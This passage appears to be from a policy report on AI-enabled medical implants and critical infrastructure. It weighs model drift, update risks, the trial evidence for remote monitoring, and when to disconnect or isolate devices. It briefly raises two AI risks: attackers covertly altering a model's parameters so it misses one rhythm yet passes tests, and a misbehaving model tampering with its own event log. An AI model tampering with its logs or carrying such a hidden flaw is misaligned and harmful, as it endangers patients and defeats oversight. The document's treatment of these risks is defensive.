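A change in patients can make a model's alarms less reliable, even if the model stays the same. For example, a heart monitor might correctly flag 95% of people with a rhythm disorder and correctly clear 95% of people without it. If one patient in five has the disorder, 83% of the monitor's alarms are right. If doctors then start giving it to healthier people, among whom one in 50 has the disorder, only 28% of its alarms are right, although it still makes mistakes at the same rate.

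Sensors and medical practice can change too. A new lead may filter the heart's signal differently from the leads in the training data. If doctors begin treating a warning sign earlier, more of the patients who show it may survive, and a model that learned to associate the sign with death will overestimate their risk.

Bret Nestor and colleagues measured a decline in model accuracy over time in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They trained models on older records from an intensive care unit in Boston and tested them on later ones. The hospital had changed its record-keeping system in 2008, so the same medical facts appeared in a different form. For one type of model that predicted deaths, a standard accuracy score fell by 0.29. The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking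 earns 1, so the drop was more than half the range between them.

When the team grouped the raw records into broader medical concepts, for example by combining all the different entries for heart rate, the drop was only 0.06. Better design had prevented most of the damage without any later update, which is encouraging for devices that will be hard to update.

A hospital's records probably change more abruptly than the electrical signals inside a heart, and an implant keeps the same sensors for years, so a rhythm classifier might well stay accurate for longer than Nestor's models did. But the patient's disease can progress, a new drug can alter the heartbeat, and a lead can deteriorate. Doctors can correct for some of this by changing settings with the device programmer, without updating the model.

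Updates can also reduce errors that a device has made from the start. Some defibrillators with a lead under the skin mistake part of a normal heartbeat for an extra beat, count the heart rate as too high and deliver a shock. *Device updates successfully reduce T‑wave oversensing and inappropriate shocks* (Larbig, Motloch and colleagues, 2018) found that changes to the device and its software made this less common. An implant cut off before such a change would keep making the mistake.

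### Approving model changes in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually has to ask the FDA to review it again, which is awkward for a model that needs retraining every few months. A predetermined change control plan avoids repeated reviews. The manufacturer describes planned changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in the same December 2022 law that created the rules for cyber devices, and the FDA published final guidance for AI in December 2024.

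The plan has three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining a rhythm detector on recordings from a new lead. It then sets out how it will collect the data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update, including the scores a new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks. A change within the plan needs no new application, but a change outside it, such as using the detector to diagnose a different disease, generally does.

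Such a plan shortens the wait for approval but not for delivery. Suppose a manufacturer releases an improved model every three months. A device that updates immediately runs a version that is six weeks old on average. If the device gets the latest version only at a yearly clinic visit, the average age is seven and a half months, and the device skips three of every four versions. If only a quarter of patients accept each update, as with Abbott's firmware, many will be several years behind.

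The manufacturer also has to support the old versions. It must check that a device can update directly from a very old model to the newest, and that every version still works with the current monitors and programmers. The woman in Virginia received a shock because two versions did not work well together. If patients visit only once a year, a manufacturer might do better to release one carefully tested model a year than four that most patients will skip.

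A plan can also allow a device to adapt to its own patient, within limits the FDA has approved. This needs no outside link, so it would continue after disconnection. But the device has to detect its own mistakes. A defibrillator can detect that a shock ended a fast rhythm, but it can't easily determine whether the rhythm would have ended harmlessly by itself, so it might learn to shock too readily. A doctor could correct it after reviewing the recordings, but would need to receive them first.

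### The case for leaving the model alone

A respectable argument for never updating the model is that, if nobody can change it remotely, it can't receive a malicious or careless update.

*Sensors for Context-Aware Smart Healthcare* warns that if all a company's devices use the same insecure update method, an attacker can take control of whole families of them. With AI, the attacker could slightly alter a model's parameters so that a detector misses one kind of rhythm but still passes every ordinary test, without inserting any recognisable malicious code.

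Manufacturers can sign updates digitally so that a device can check that the file came from the right company and hasn't been altered. This protects against impostors, but not against someone who has broken into the company and can sign files, or against an honest mistake by the manufacturer.

An update can do serious damage even when nobody intends harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many in hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Computers that were offline during that time were not affected, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed ones by hand.

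Slow delivery gives some protection against this kind of accident. Clinics installed Abbott's firmware on about 560 implants a day, so a serious fault discovered after a week would have affected fewer than 4,000 patients. An automatic update could have reached hundreds of thousands in that time. Manufacturers can get part of this benefit by sending an update to a small group first, but small groups reveal only common faults. A manufacturer would need a trial group of about 100,000 devices to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a fault that affects 0.003% of devices.

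A frozen model is also easier to evaluate. The results of a clinical trial continue to apply to the version in the patient's chest, and doctors can learn how it behaves. If it tends to mistake exercise for a dangerous rhythm, they can adjust the settings for an athlete and expect the adjustment to keep working.

The argument is strongest for a narrow model with a stable input, such as a rhythm classifier that performed well in a long trial. It is much weaker for a model that reads hospital records, whose format may change, or for a general model that people may learn to mislead in ways its makers did not foresee. It also assumes the model was good to begin with. Freezing a model that fails to treat one patient in 1,000 keeps that failure for as long as the device is in use.

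Firmware can still be updated when the model is frozen. Abbott's update changed which commands a pacemaker would accept, and a manufacturer could make that sort of repair without changing a learned rhythm detector. The device would still need some way to receive the repair, but a wand in a clinic would be enough.

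## What is lost when remote monitoring stops

At a yearly visit, clinic staff can install a firmware repair and collect whatever the device has recorded since the last visit, but some of those records will be a year old. Closing an outbound link therefore mainly delays access to the data, and researchers have measured this delay for heart implants in a series of randomised trials.

### How much sooner doctors learn of a problem

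The TRUST trial followed 1,339 people with defibrillators for 15 months. Researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of them to Biotronik's home monitoring and the rest to ordinary clinic visits every three months. The monitored patients also came to the clinic at the start and end of the year-long comparison. In between, doctors checked their data remotely and called them in only if necessary.

In a trial led by Niraj Varma, doctors typically evaluated an abnormal heart rhythm within two days when patients were remotely monitored and after 36 days when they were not. For episodes the patient couldn't feel, the medians were 1 day and 41.5 days, according to *Expert Consensus Statement*, the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's guidance on monitoring (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026). Monitored patients had 45% fewer in-hospital checks, with no increase in deaths, strokes or operations. Biotronik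 sponsored the trial, and Varma was a consultant to the company, as MDedge reported. However, other manufacturers' systems have given similar results. In CONNECT, a trial of 1,997 patients with Medtronic devices, monitoring cut the time from an event to a medical decision from 22 days to 4.6.

The 36-day delay is probably shorter than what most disconnected patients would face. If problems arise at random and nobody notices them between visits, the average wait before a problem is found is half the gap between visits. That is about six weeks for someone who visits every three months and six months for someone who visits once a year.

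Remote monitoring is still not an emergency service. Clinics don't watch the data around the clock, and Varma gives one business day as the recommended time for reacting to the most serious alerts. A patient whose heart stops at night depends on the defibrillator, whether or not it is connected.

Finding a problem earlier also helps a patient only as much as the treatment that follows. Atrial fibrillation causes more than 60% of pacemaker alerts in one large database that Watanabe and colleagues cite. Doctors can give blood thinners to prevent strokes, but two recent trials in patients whose implants had detected short, silent episodes gave mixed results. In one, apixaban cut strokes and other clots by 37% compared with aspirin but caused more major bleeding. In the other, edoxaban caused more bleeding without a clear benefit. For these patients, learning of an episode a month sooner may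 make very little difference.

### Whether monitoring saves lives

The best evidence that remote monitoring helps patients comes from people with heart failure, whose hearts pump too weakly for the body's needs. Hindricks, Taborsky and colleagues (2014), in *Implant-based multiparameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure (IN-TIME)*, studied 664 of them at 36 hospitals in Australia, Europe and Israel. All had recently received a defibrillator, and the researchers randomly assigned half to daily monitoring in addition to usual care. After a year, 10 of the 333 monitored patients had died, compared with 27 of the 331 others. The trial's main measure, a score combining death, hospital stays for heart failure and the patient's condition, worsened in 18.9% of monitored patients and 27.2% of the rest.

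This trial, also paid for by Biotronik, measured a 63% reduction in deaths. If that figure is right, monitoring 19 or 20 such patients for a year prevents one death. But there were only 37 deaths in all, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. The measured reduction is also suspiciously large. Beta-blockers, one of the main drug treatments for heart failure, cut deaths by about a third in their big trials, and it would be surprising if a phone call prompted by a bedside monitor did twice as well.

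A larger and longer trial, REM-HF, found no benefit. *Remote management of heart failure using implantable electronic devices* (Morgan, Kitt and colleagues, 2017) reports that the trial followed 1,650 patients at nine English hospitals for a median of 2.8 years. Half sent data from their implants every week, and trained staff reviewed it. In that group, 349 of 824 patients died or had an unplanned hospital stay for heart or circulation problems, compared with 347 of 826 in the group with usual care (42% in both). The result makes a reduction of more than about 13% in this combined outcome unlikely.

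The staff reviewed 79,325 downloads and acted on 3,534 occasions, or about once every 22 downloads, but this made no measurable difference to how the patients fared.

### Why the trials disagree

IN-TIME's patients sent data automatically every day. REM-HF's patients sent it weekly, and after a year only 66% had sent it at least three weeks in four. REM-HF also switched off automatic alerts for heart failure, so a worsening patient could wait a week or more for someone to look at their data. Less frequent monitoring is the most popular explanation for the trials' different results, and *Contemporary Advances in Cardiac Remote Monitoring* cites an earlier analysis in which only daily monitoring reduced deaths. But a newer analysis by Veres and colleagues found no significant difference between daily and less frequent reporting.

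The trials also differed in who acted on the data. In IN-TIME, a central unit in Leipzig checked that each hospital had noticed important events, though the local doctors decided what to do (*Implant-based multi-parameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure and a defibrillator*). REM-HF relied on one trained person at each hospital, following a handbook. The central unit may well have caught things that one person would miss. The amount of contact doesn't explain much, however, because IN-TIME's doctors contacted 71% of monitored patients at least once, according to *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*, and REM-HF's staff took some action for 73%.

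The two trials also had different patients. In IN-TIME, 57% had symptoms that markedly limited ordinary activity, compared with 30% in REM-HF, so IN-TIME's patients may have had more to gain from remote monitoring. Morgan and colleagues point out, however, that the two trials had similar death rates. They also mention that IN-TIME's benefit may have come mainly from patients with atrial fibrillation, but REM-HF had more patients with a history of the condition and found no benefit among them either.

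The trials also differed in when monitoring began, which is less discussed but seems at least as important. IN-TIME began a month or so after the implant operation, when doctors may still have been finding the right settings and drugs. REM-HF accepted only patients who had had their implant for at least six months and whose doctors already considered their settings and drugs optimal. Monitoring can't correct mistakes that doctors have already corrected. If this is right, a patient loses most by disconnecting in the first year.

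### What the combined evidence supports

*Enhancing Heart Failure Management* (Veres, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 randomised trials covering 11,232 heart failure patients. Across the seven trials that reported deaths in a suitable form, the death rate was 17% lower with monitoring (plausible range 4% to 28%). Hospital stays for heart failure did not clearly fall, which is odd if monitoring works by catching the disease early. Monitoring may send some people to hospital in time to save them. Alternatively, the seven trials may have had more favourable results than the eight others that compared deaths but could not be included in the calculation. An earlier analysis, *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, found a 10% reduction in deaths that could easily have been due to chance.

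Even a small effect on survival would outweigh the known risk of an attack. Suppose 5% of heart failure patients die each year without monitoring. A 17% reduction in deaths would prevent about one death per 120 patient-years, and a 4% reduction about one per 500. Both rates are far above the earlier illustrative limit for radio attacks, one per 17,000 patient-years. But if REM-HF is the better guide, monitoring prevents no deaths in stable patients, and the remaining reasons to keep the link are earlier detection and fewer visits.

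*Expert consensus statement on practical management of the remote device clinic* (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023), an international statement, recommends monitoring as standard care, based on evidence it rates at the strongest level, but describes the benefit in heart failure as "still controversial". This is a fair reading of the trials. It also suggests that when Medtronic defended home monitoring during the Conexus affair, it had better evidence for its claims about early detection and fewer visits than for its claim about survival.

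Varma reports that remote monitoring is never activated in about half of the implants capable of it. Patients with those implants get none of these benefits and may still carry a radio that an attacker could use. Switching the radio off would take away little that they have now, but setting up the monitor would usually be better.

### Failing leads and batteries

The implant monitors the heart and also tests its own equipment. To check a lead, it sends a small electrical pulse down the wire and measures the resistance. A sharp rise suggests a broken wire, and a sharp fall suggests damaged insulation. A reading within the normal range can still be worrying if it has doubled since last month, so a series of measurements is more useful than one taken at a visit.

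A damaged lead can also produce electrical noise that the defibrillator mistakes for a dangerous rhythm. Doctors who see the recording early can replace the lead or change the settings before the patient gets an inappropriate shock. Watanabe and colleagues report that in ECOST, a French trial, 5.0% of monitored patients had an inappropriate shock within 27 months, compared with 10.4% of the others. Veres and colleagues pooled four trials and found a reduction, but it was too uncertain to count as established.

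Battery faults are the clearest example of the harm a long gap between visits can do. If a fault starts at a random time and the battery fails 90 days after the first warning sign, a device checked every 180 days has an even chance of failing before anyone sees the warning. With yearly visits, the chance is about three in four. An implant can also warn the patient directly without a connection, as Abbott's defibrillators did by vibrating, but the patient has to notice the warning and know what it means.

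Recalls depend heavily on this kind of monitoring. When a manufacturer discovers that some of its leads or batteries fail early, doctors usually prefer to leave the devices in place and monitor them, because most will never fail and surgery to replace them has its own risks. Watanabe and colleagues give continuous daily monitoring of recalled devices their strongest recommendation. Without it, clinics would have to see these patients much more often. Monthly visits for 10,000 patients would require 120,000 appointments a year, and a fault could still develop the day after a visit.

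The pooled data also helps manufacturers discover when a recall is needed. If one lead in 1,000 has a defect, a clinic with 500 patients will probably see one case or none, and its doctors will have no reason to suspect a pattern. A manufacturer receiving data from 100,000 patients could see about 100 cases. Disconnecting one patient's device barely affects this, but disconnecting every device of a given model would leave the manufacturer waiting for clinics to report failures one at a time.

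### Noticing that a model has gone wrong

A failing lead changes a measurement that engineers know how to interpret, but a failing model may keep producing answers that look ordinary. Detecting the problem requires a record of the model's input, its output, the version running and what the device did next. Someone also has to establish the right answer, usually by having a doctor review the recording.

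The device must keep some of the recordings that the model classified as normal. Otherwise, reviewers can count false alarms but not missed episodes, and a model that gradually stops detecting a dangerous rhythm will appear to be improving because it raises fewer alarms. A random sample would suffice if it is large enough to include a few of the rare events.

One patient's records are seldom enough to reveal that a model's error rate has risen. Suppose a model judges ten episodes a year in each patient and its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A single patient would go from one error every two years to one a year, which nobody would notice. Among 1,000 connected patients, errors would rise from about 10 to 19 a week, and a careful manufacturer would suspect a problem within a week or two.

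The same manufacturer could still find the problem if the devices were disconnected and each patient came in once a year. About 19 patients would come in each week, bringing only the few recordings made since the change. The manufacturer would need about ten weeks to collect as many of these recordings as the connected group sends in one week. That delay is tolerable if a model gets slightly worse over several years, but far too long if a bad update makes a defibrillator ignore a deadly rhythm.

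A disconnected device can also run out of storage. According to Watanabe and colleagues, one of Biotronik's implanted heart monitors holds 60 episodes and one of Medtronic's holds 100. A patient with two false alarms a day would fill the smaller memory in a month. New recordings may then overwrite old ones, leaving only the last month's recordings to review at a yearly visit. Daily counts of alarms, treatments and sensor faults take up very little space, so the device could keep those for years even if it had to discard the recordings.

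A general model that runs equipment needs a fuller log, covering the instructions it received, the commands it issued and any attempt to access anything it shouldn't. The log is more trustworthy if the machine promptly sends a copy elsewhere, because an intruder who controls the machine, or a model that behaves badly, may be able to alter the log stored there but not the copy already sent.

### What makers must do after sale

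In the United States, a manufacturer must generally tell the FDA within 30 days about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. These rules cover all medical devices. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a model's performance in use, but it is not binding. The law also requires manufacturers of cyber devices to look for security weaknesses after sale.

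The EU's AI Act is more explicit, requiring manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that they record events automatically throughout their life and people can oversee them while they are in use. Manufacturers must also collect and analyse data on the systems' performance after sale. Most medical devices with AI are high-risk under the Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into medical devices and other regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. For stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the meantime, European makers of medical devices must still follow the older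 device rules, which require them to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

A disconnected device could meet many of these requirements with stored data:

| Duty | Would stored data and visits be enough? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically | Yes | The memory may fill up between visits |
| Analyse performance after sale | Mostly, if clinics pass the records on | Results arrive late, and some patients miss visits |
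| Report deaths and serious incidents | Yes, once someone tells the manufacturer | Nobody may connect the harm with the device |
| Look for security weaknesses | Partly, since laboratory tests need no link | Attacks on devices in use may go unseen |
| Let people oversee the system in use | Only if someone is with the device | A record read later can't stop a mistake |

The reporting deadlines offer less protection than they appear to, because the 30 days in the American rule start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and the European deadlines work in much the same way. A manufacturer could report every incident on time even if some faults had gone unnoticed for 11 months.

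### Attacks and faults that nobody sees

Disconnecting a device makes an attack less likely but also makes a successful one harder to detect. For example, someone might switch off one of an implant's treatments during a check-up through a compromised programmer, the device clinicians use to adjust the implant. A daily report that included the settings could reveal the change the next morning. Without reports, the change could go unnoticed until the next visit, or until the patient needed the treatment and did not receive it.

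If a connected implant stops reporting, clinic staff can call the patient and find out why. They lose this warning when the implant is disconnected, because it then sends nothing whether it is working or not. Even with a connected implant, staff can't react to every missed message. In TRUST, about 87% of the daily transmissions arrived, according to *Automatic remote monitoring utilizing daily transmissions* (2017), so the average patient missed nearly one day a week. Most gaps have ordinary causes, such as a holiday or an unplugged monitor, but several days in a row without a transmission are worth a call.

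Monitoring takes a lot of work. The consensus statement recommends at least three full-time staff for every 1,000 monitored patients, and Varma notes that most unscheduled transmissions need no action. An understaffed clinic may receive data showing a fault and still miss it. If nobody reviews the data, the device carries the risks of being connected without the oversight that justified connecting it.

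### Sending data out and nothing in

An outbound-only link would keep most of what the trials tested. In REM-HF, staff responded to the data mainly by phoning patients, consulting doctors and giving advice. Of their 5,536 actions, 328 (6%) were advice to visit the device clinic, where someone could change the implant's settings. IN-TIME's staff also worked by telephone. Neither trial depended on reprogramming implants remotely, so any benefit from monitoring should remain even if nothing sent from outside can change the treatment.

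A factory could use a one-way gateway to strictly enforce a rule that data flows in only one direction, but for an implant, the rule would still have to allow requests for data.

The patient's privacy would still be at risk. Reports reveal a person's illness and treatment, and a gap of several nights in a bedside monitor's data may also reveal that the patient is away. Japanese patients' data is sent to manufacturers' servers outside Japan. Watanabe and colleagues list product development and research among the uses of the data and want clinics to explain this and obtain written consent. Some clinics also use an outside company's software to combine reports from several manufacturers, which puts the data in one more place where someone could steal it.

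Sending less data would reduce the exposure. An implant could transmit a daily "all well" and send a heart recording only after an alert. This would suit a patient who mainly wants to know about a failing battery, but the manufacturer would lose the ordinary recordings it needs to find out what a model fails to detect. One compromise is to send the brief reports by radio and collect a sample of full recordings at clinic visits.

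Losing remote correction matters more for some devices than others. Doctors can already change the detection settings of some implanted heart monitors over the internet, which lets them reduce false alarms without a hospital visit. An outbound-only rule would prevent these changes, including forged ones. However, the monitors give no treatment, so a forged setting could hide an episode, though it couldn't deliver a shock. A pacemaker patient would have to travel to a clinic to have settings changed, as most still do when monitoring reveals a problem.

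The delay is more serious for a machine that can do damage quickly. If an AI controls a remote pumping station and the outgoing data shows pressure rising, engineers in another city can see the danger but can't close a valve. They need either someone at the station or an independent cut-off that works without them.

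## Deciding, disconnecting and checking the result

Cutting a device's connection prevents some harm but also causes some. By roughly estimating both, the owner can at least find out which guesses the decision depends on. If they decide to go ahead, they then have to disconnect the device, make sure it stays disconnected, and reconnect it safely if the danger passes.

### The comparison

Cutting a link makes sense if

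p × H × f > F + U + M

The left side is the harm the cut prevents in an average year. Here p is the yearly chance of a serious attack, H is the harm the attack would do, and f is the share of that harm the cut would prevent. The right side is the harm the cut causes each year, with F from lost function, U from late or missed updates, and M from lost monitoring. All the harms have to be in the same unit, such as deaths.

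The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) asks manufacturers to judge a weakness by how likely someone is to exploit it, how that would affect the device, and how badly it could hurt a patient. These correspond roughly to p and H. The share f, which is easier to forget, is below 1 if an attacker could use another link or was already inside the device before it was disconnected.

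Suppose 100,000 patients have a defibrillator that reports through a home monitor, and the reports prevent one death a year for every 1,000 patients. All figures in this example are invented. Cutting the link would cause 100 more deaths a year, all counted under M. F and U are zero, because the defibrillator would still treat the patient on its own and a clinic could still update it with a wand.

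Suppose an attack through the link would kill 1,000 of these patients. If cutting the link would prevent all those deaths (f = 1), it saves lives overall only if the chance of an attack is above 10% a year. If it would prevent half of them, the chance has to be above 20%.

The answer depends on M. The combined trial results for heart failure patients suggest that monitoring might save about 850 lives a year in a group this size, which would raise the threshold from 10% to 85%. If the REM-HF trial is the better guide, monitoring saves no lives, and even a tiny chance of an attack would justify the cut, counting only deaths. The evidence about monitoring may therefore matter as much to the decision as the evidence about attackers.

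### Smaller cuts and unusual patients

An owner can often limit a link instead of removing it. Suppose the manufacturer changes the implants so that they answer a monitor's requests for data but accept nothing else from it. The reports continue, so this change would cause fewer deaths than removing the link, perhaps 5 a year, from problems that staff could otherwise have corrected remotely. If this outbound-only link prevents 90% of the deaths in an attack, and false reports that mislead doctors cause the rest, the change is expected to save more lives than it loses when the chance of an attack is above about 0.6% a year, or one attack in 180 years.

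Removing the link altogether then looks much worse than before. It would prevent only the remaining 100 deaths in an attack and would cause another 95 deaths a year, so it would save lives overall only if the yearly chance of an attack were above 95%. Because the formula compares a cut with leaving the link as it is, it can make a drastic cut look reasonable when a mild one would have prevented most of the harm. It is better to start with the useful measure that does the least harm and work out what each further step would add.

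The same method works for a single patient. Monitoring lowers this patient's risk of dying by one in 1,000 a year, so cutting the link is worthwhile if the chance that someone will use it to kill the patient is higher than that. The earlier illustrative limit for radio attacks, one per 17,000 patient-years, is far lower. For a vice president, one in 1,000 is a plausible estimate, and Cheney's doctors were close enough to make up for some of the lost monitoring. If a handful of the 100,000 patients are likely targets, that is a reason to turn off only their radios.

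| Decision | Deaths prevented if an attack happens | Lives lost each year | Yearly chance of attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the link, f = 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Cut the link, f = 0.5 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Make it outbound-only | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Go from outbound-only to no link | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Cut it for one likely target | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

### What the numbers leave out

Nobody knows p. According to the FDA's February 2026 guidance, as quoted by the security vendor Censinet, it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident" from past data or modelling. The owner can still use the formula by solving it for the value of p at which a cut becomes worthwhile, as in the table, and then asking whether the real chance could plausibly be that high.

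Even this can be hard to answer. Wireless home monitoring has been on the American market for about 20 years with no known mass attack on implants. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 15% a year. The record alone therefore can't rule out the 10% that would justify a full cut, though the difficulty of the attack and the lack of an obvious motive suggest a lower chance. No one knows whether the chance is above the 0.6% that would justify allowing only outbound connections, but that restriction gives up so little that a cautious manufacturer might reasonably choose it anyway.

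The chance of an attack is also changing. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms in a Reuters survey had seen breaches rise by 30% to 100% in October, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*.

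Whether such a rise matters depends on the threshold and on whether the attack would come through a manufacturer's servers or an implant's radio. An increase in p from 0.4% to 0.8% would make the outbound-only link worthwhile, but the full cut would still cause more deaths than it prevented if p rose from 2% to 4%.

The formula also averages harm over time, so it treats a 10% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths the same as 100 certain deaths a year. But an attack could strike every device at once, and 1,000 emergencies on one day would overwhelm hospitals. Some patients might then die who would have survived if only their own device had been attacked. Other people might refuse implants for years afterwards. The owner should therefore estimate H for a simultaneous attack instead of multiplying the harm from an attack on one device by the number of devices.

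Some people would also give a disaster extra weight because so many would die together. That view is defensible, but it can lead to more deaths on average. Counting each death in a mass attack twice would halve the threshold to 5%. If the real chance were 6%, the owner would then accept 100 deaths a year to prevent an average of 60. Nobody could say which 100 patients monitoring would have saved, so their deaths are easy to overlook. A manufacturer has another reason to overlook them, because families are much more likely to sue over an attack than over a warning that never came.

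However, the disconnection doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose the chance of an attack is 4% over the coming year, and a specific warning suggests that 3.5 percentage points of that risk fall in the next three months. Cutting the link for the whole year would cause 100 deaths and prevent an average of 40, while cutting it for only those three months would cause 25 and prevent an average of 35. This works only if the warning comes in time and the owner can disconnect quickly.

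### Preparing to isolate

Governments now want operators of power, water and other essential services to prepare for this kind of temporary cut. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, set them a target of isolating their vital systems for three months while keeping essential services running. CISA started an American version in May 2026 with a looser target of weeks to months, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The American Hospital Association (2026) told hospitals about the initiative. On 28 July CISA (2026) announced *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems*, a detailed guide that it and the ASD produced with the FBI and international partners.

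The advice isn't binding, though Crowell & Moring, a law firm, thinks American operators will find it hard to ignore after an incident. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, ASD official Heidi Hutchison explained the Australian target by saying that a company might manage for a week or two without its billing system, but three months would hurt. A target that long makes the company work out in advance what it can't do without.

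The operator first decides which customers must not lose supply, such as emergency services, and how much they need, for example in megawatts or gallons of water a day. It then lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver that amount.

If the list leaves something out, the service fails during isolation. The ASD cites Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, as an example of how closely office and control systems can depend on each other. After intruders broke into its office computers in 2021, the company shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution, and the US east coast was short of fuel for a week. The opposite mistake is to call nearly everything vital. Hutchison expects some businesses to include systems that aren't needed to keep water or power flowing. The isolated network is then almost as large as the original and has nearly as many ways in.

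Next, the operator maps every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, links to cloud services and other utilities, and radio, mobile and satellite links. It records who owns each link, what it carries and how long the plant could do without it. The NCSC warns that a radio link inside a plant may not appear on the network diagram.

Outsiders are often the first to find equipment that is missing from an operator's map of its connections. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported that attackers had hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. An industry group said that much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, and some of it had no password. Ampyx Cyber cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone can find online. The NCSC wants operators to search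 for their own equipment from outside their networks before attackers do, and to cover every internet address they own, including those they think are unused.

### Building the cut and deciding when to use it

The operator also needs suitable places to cut connections. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want vital systems physically separated from other networks and their backup power supplies unreachable from the office network. They accept using software settings to separate traffic on shared equipment only as a temporary measure. A drill quickly reveals a badly placed isolation point, because staff can't cut one connection without losing another they need, or data keeps flowing after the cut.

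The guide tells operators to decide in advance what will trigger each stage of isolation, but leaves the choice of triggers to them. Sensible triggers might include a break-in at a supplier, an intruder on the office network, or a government warning about the same make of equipment. Someone also needs the authority to act at any hour. If the triggers are too strict, the operator won't use the plan in a real emergency. Triggers that are too loose will interrupt staff so often that they tire of the interruptions and find ways around them.

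Waiting for signs of an intruder may mean waiting too long. CISA tells operators to assume that attackers already have some access to the control network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, the head of Xage Security, similarly said that attackers often get in through trusted connections long before anyone responds and that "isolation on its own is not enough". Greatwood's company sells security products, but his point is sound. Earlier access by attackers lowers f in the formula. If software that intruders have already installed could do half the harm without further instructions, disconnecting can prevent at most the other half.

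### Disconnecting in stages

The guide illustrates a gradual disconnection with an imaginary electricity transmission company, which goes through five stages:

1. It stops staff who work elsewhere from reaching the control systems.
2. It stops staff on the premises from reaching them remotely.
3. It cuts every connection between the control systems and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important connections to other companies' control systems.
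5. It isolates the control systems completely.

Blocking remote workers closes a common route into the system, and the main drawback is some extra travel. With full isolation, staff may have to coordinate with neighbouring companies manually or by phone, because their computers can no longer do it. Hutchison called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". The guide still calls for every operator to work towards being capable of it, because a company that has practised only the easy stages can't be sure of managing the hardest one in a crisis.

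After each stage of disconnection, the operator can compare supply with the service target set at the beginning of the plan. If supply has dropped below the target, that stage cut a vital connection. The operator can then restore it, replace it with manual work, or accept the shortfall, depending on how serious the threat is.

A plant with good controls may not need to go through the stages in order. If attackers have broken into one supplier, the NCSC suggests cutting off only that supplier. It also describes isolating a whole site except for a one-way gateway that keeps sending readings out, so engineers elsewhere can still monitor it. Someone should check that those readings stay within the expected range, since equipment inside the site may already be faulty or under an intruder's control. The outbound-only link in the worked example also kept most of the monitoring at little risk.

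### Testing the plan and watching for reconnection

Even a test that isolates every vital system, as the guide recommends, is easier than isolating them in a national crisis. A test on an ordinary weekday can rely on suppliers and deliveries, but in a crisis every operator would want the same engineers, fuel and chemicals at once.

A short test, such as a weekend drill, also can't show whether supplies will last, but a simple calculation can. A waterworks that uses 40 kilograms of a treatment chemical a day and stores 2,000 kilograms will run out after 50 days, well short of three months.

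Some operators have managed without a rehearsed plan. iTnews notes that Ukrainian engineers isolated substations by hand during Russian attacks on the power grid in 2015 and 2016. This improvisation depends on staff who can still run the equipment manually.

The guide recommends testing the isolation regularly by trying to connect in both directions between the vital network and the outside. If a test message gets through, the isolation has failed. Staff should also check the network equipment for new routes between the two sides, and protect the accounts that control this equipment, because an intruder who can change a router's settings can restore the connection.

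The guide lists missed patches, less visibility from outside, and infected removable media as risks of running in isolation. Missed patches and visits by people carrying memory sticks accumulate, so the daily risk is higher at the end of a three-month isolation than at the beginning.

The guide also covers sites that can't isolate fully, for example because they need a connection for safety. If such a site has to use a phone company's lines, the guide says to treat them as hostile and encrypt the traffic with a separate device.

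Every operator, isolated or not, should be able to rebuild its vital systems from scratch, in case disconnection fails or comes too late. This requires spare equipment and offline copies of firmware and settings that staff have tested. In drills, staff should check whether the rebuild stalls because it needs something from outside, such as a supplier's licence server.

### The same steps for one device

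A hospital that wants to disconnect a bedside monitor, or a doctor who wants to turn off an implant's radio, can follow a shorter version of the plan.

| Step | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find every affected device | Search under each name the model is sold under | An unlisted one turns up on a ward |
| Turn off radios and unplug cables | Look for the device from outside, for longer than its reporting cycle | It appears on a network, or a report arrives |
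| Decide who may restore the link | Put that person's name on the device and in its records | The cable is back in and nobody knows why |
| Tell users what has stopped working | Set off a test alarm and see who comes | Staff wait for an alert that can't reach them |
| Update and inspect | Compare the software and settings with a saved copy | Something has changed and nobody can explain it |
| Reconnect | Start with one device on a restricted network | It contacts an address it has no reason to contact |

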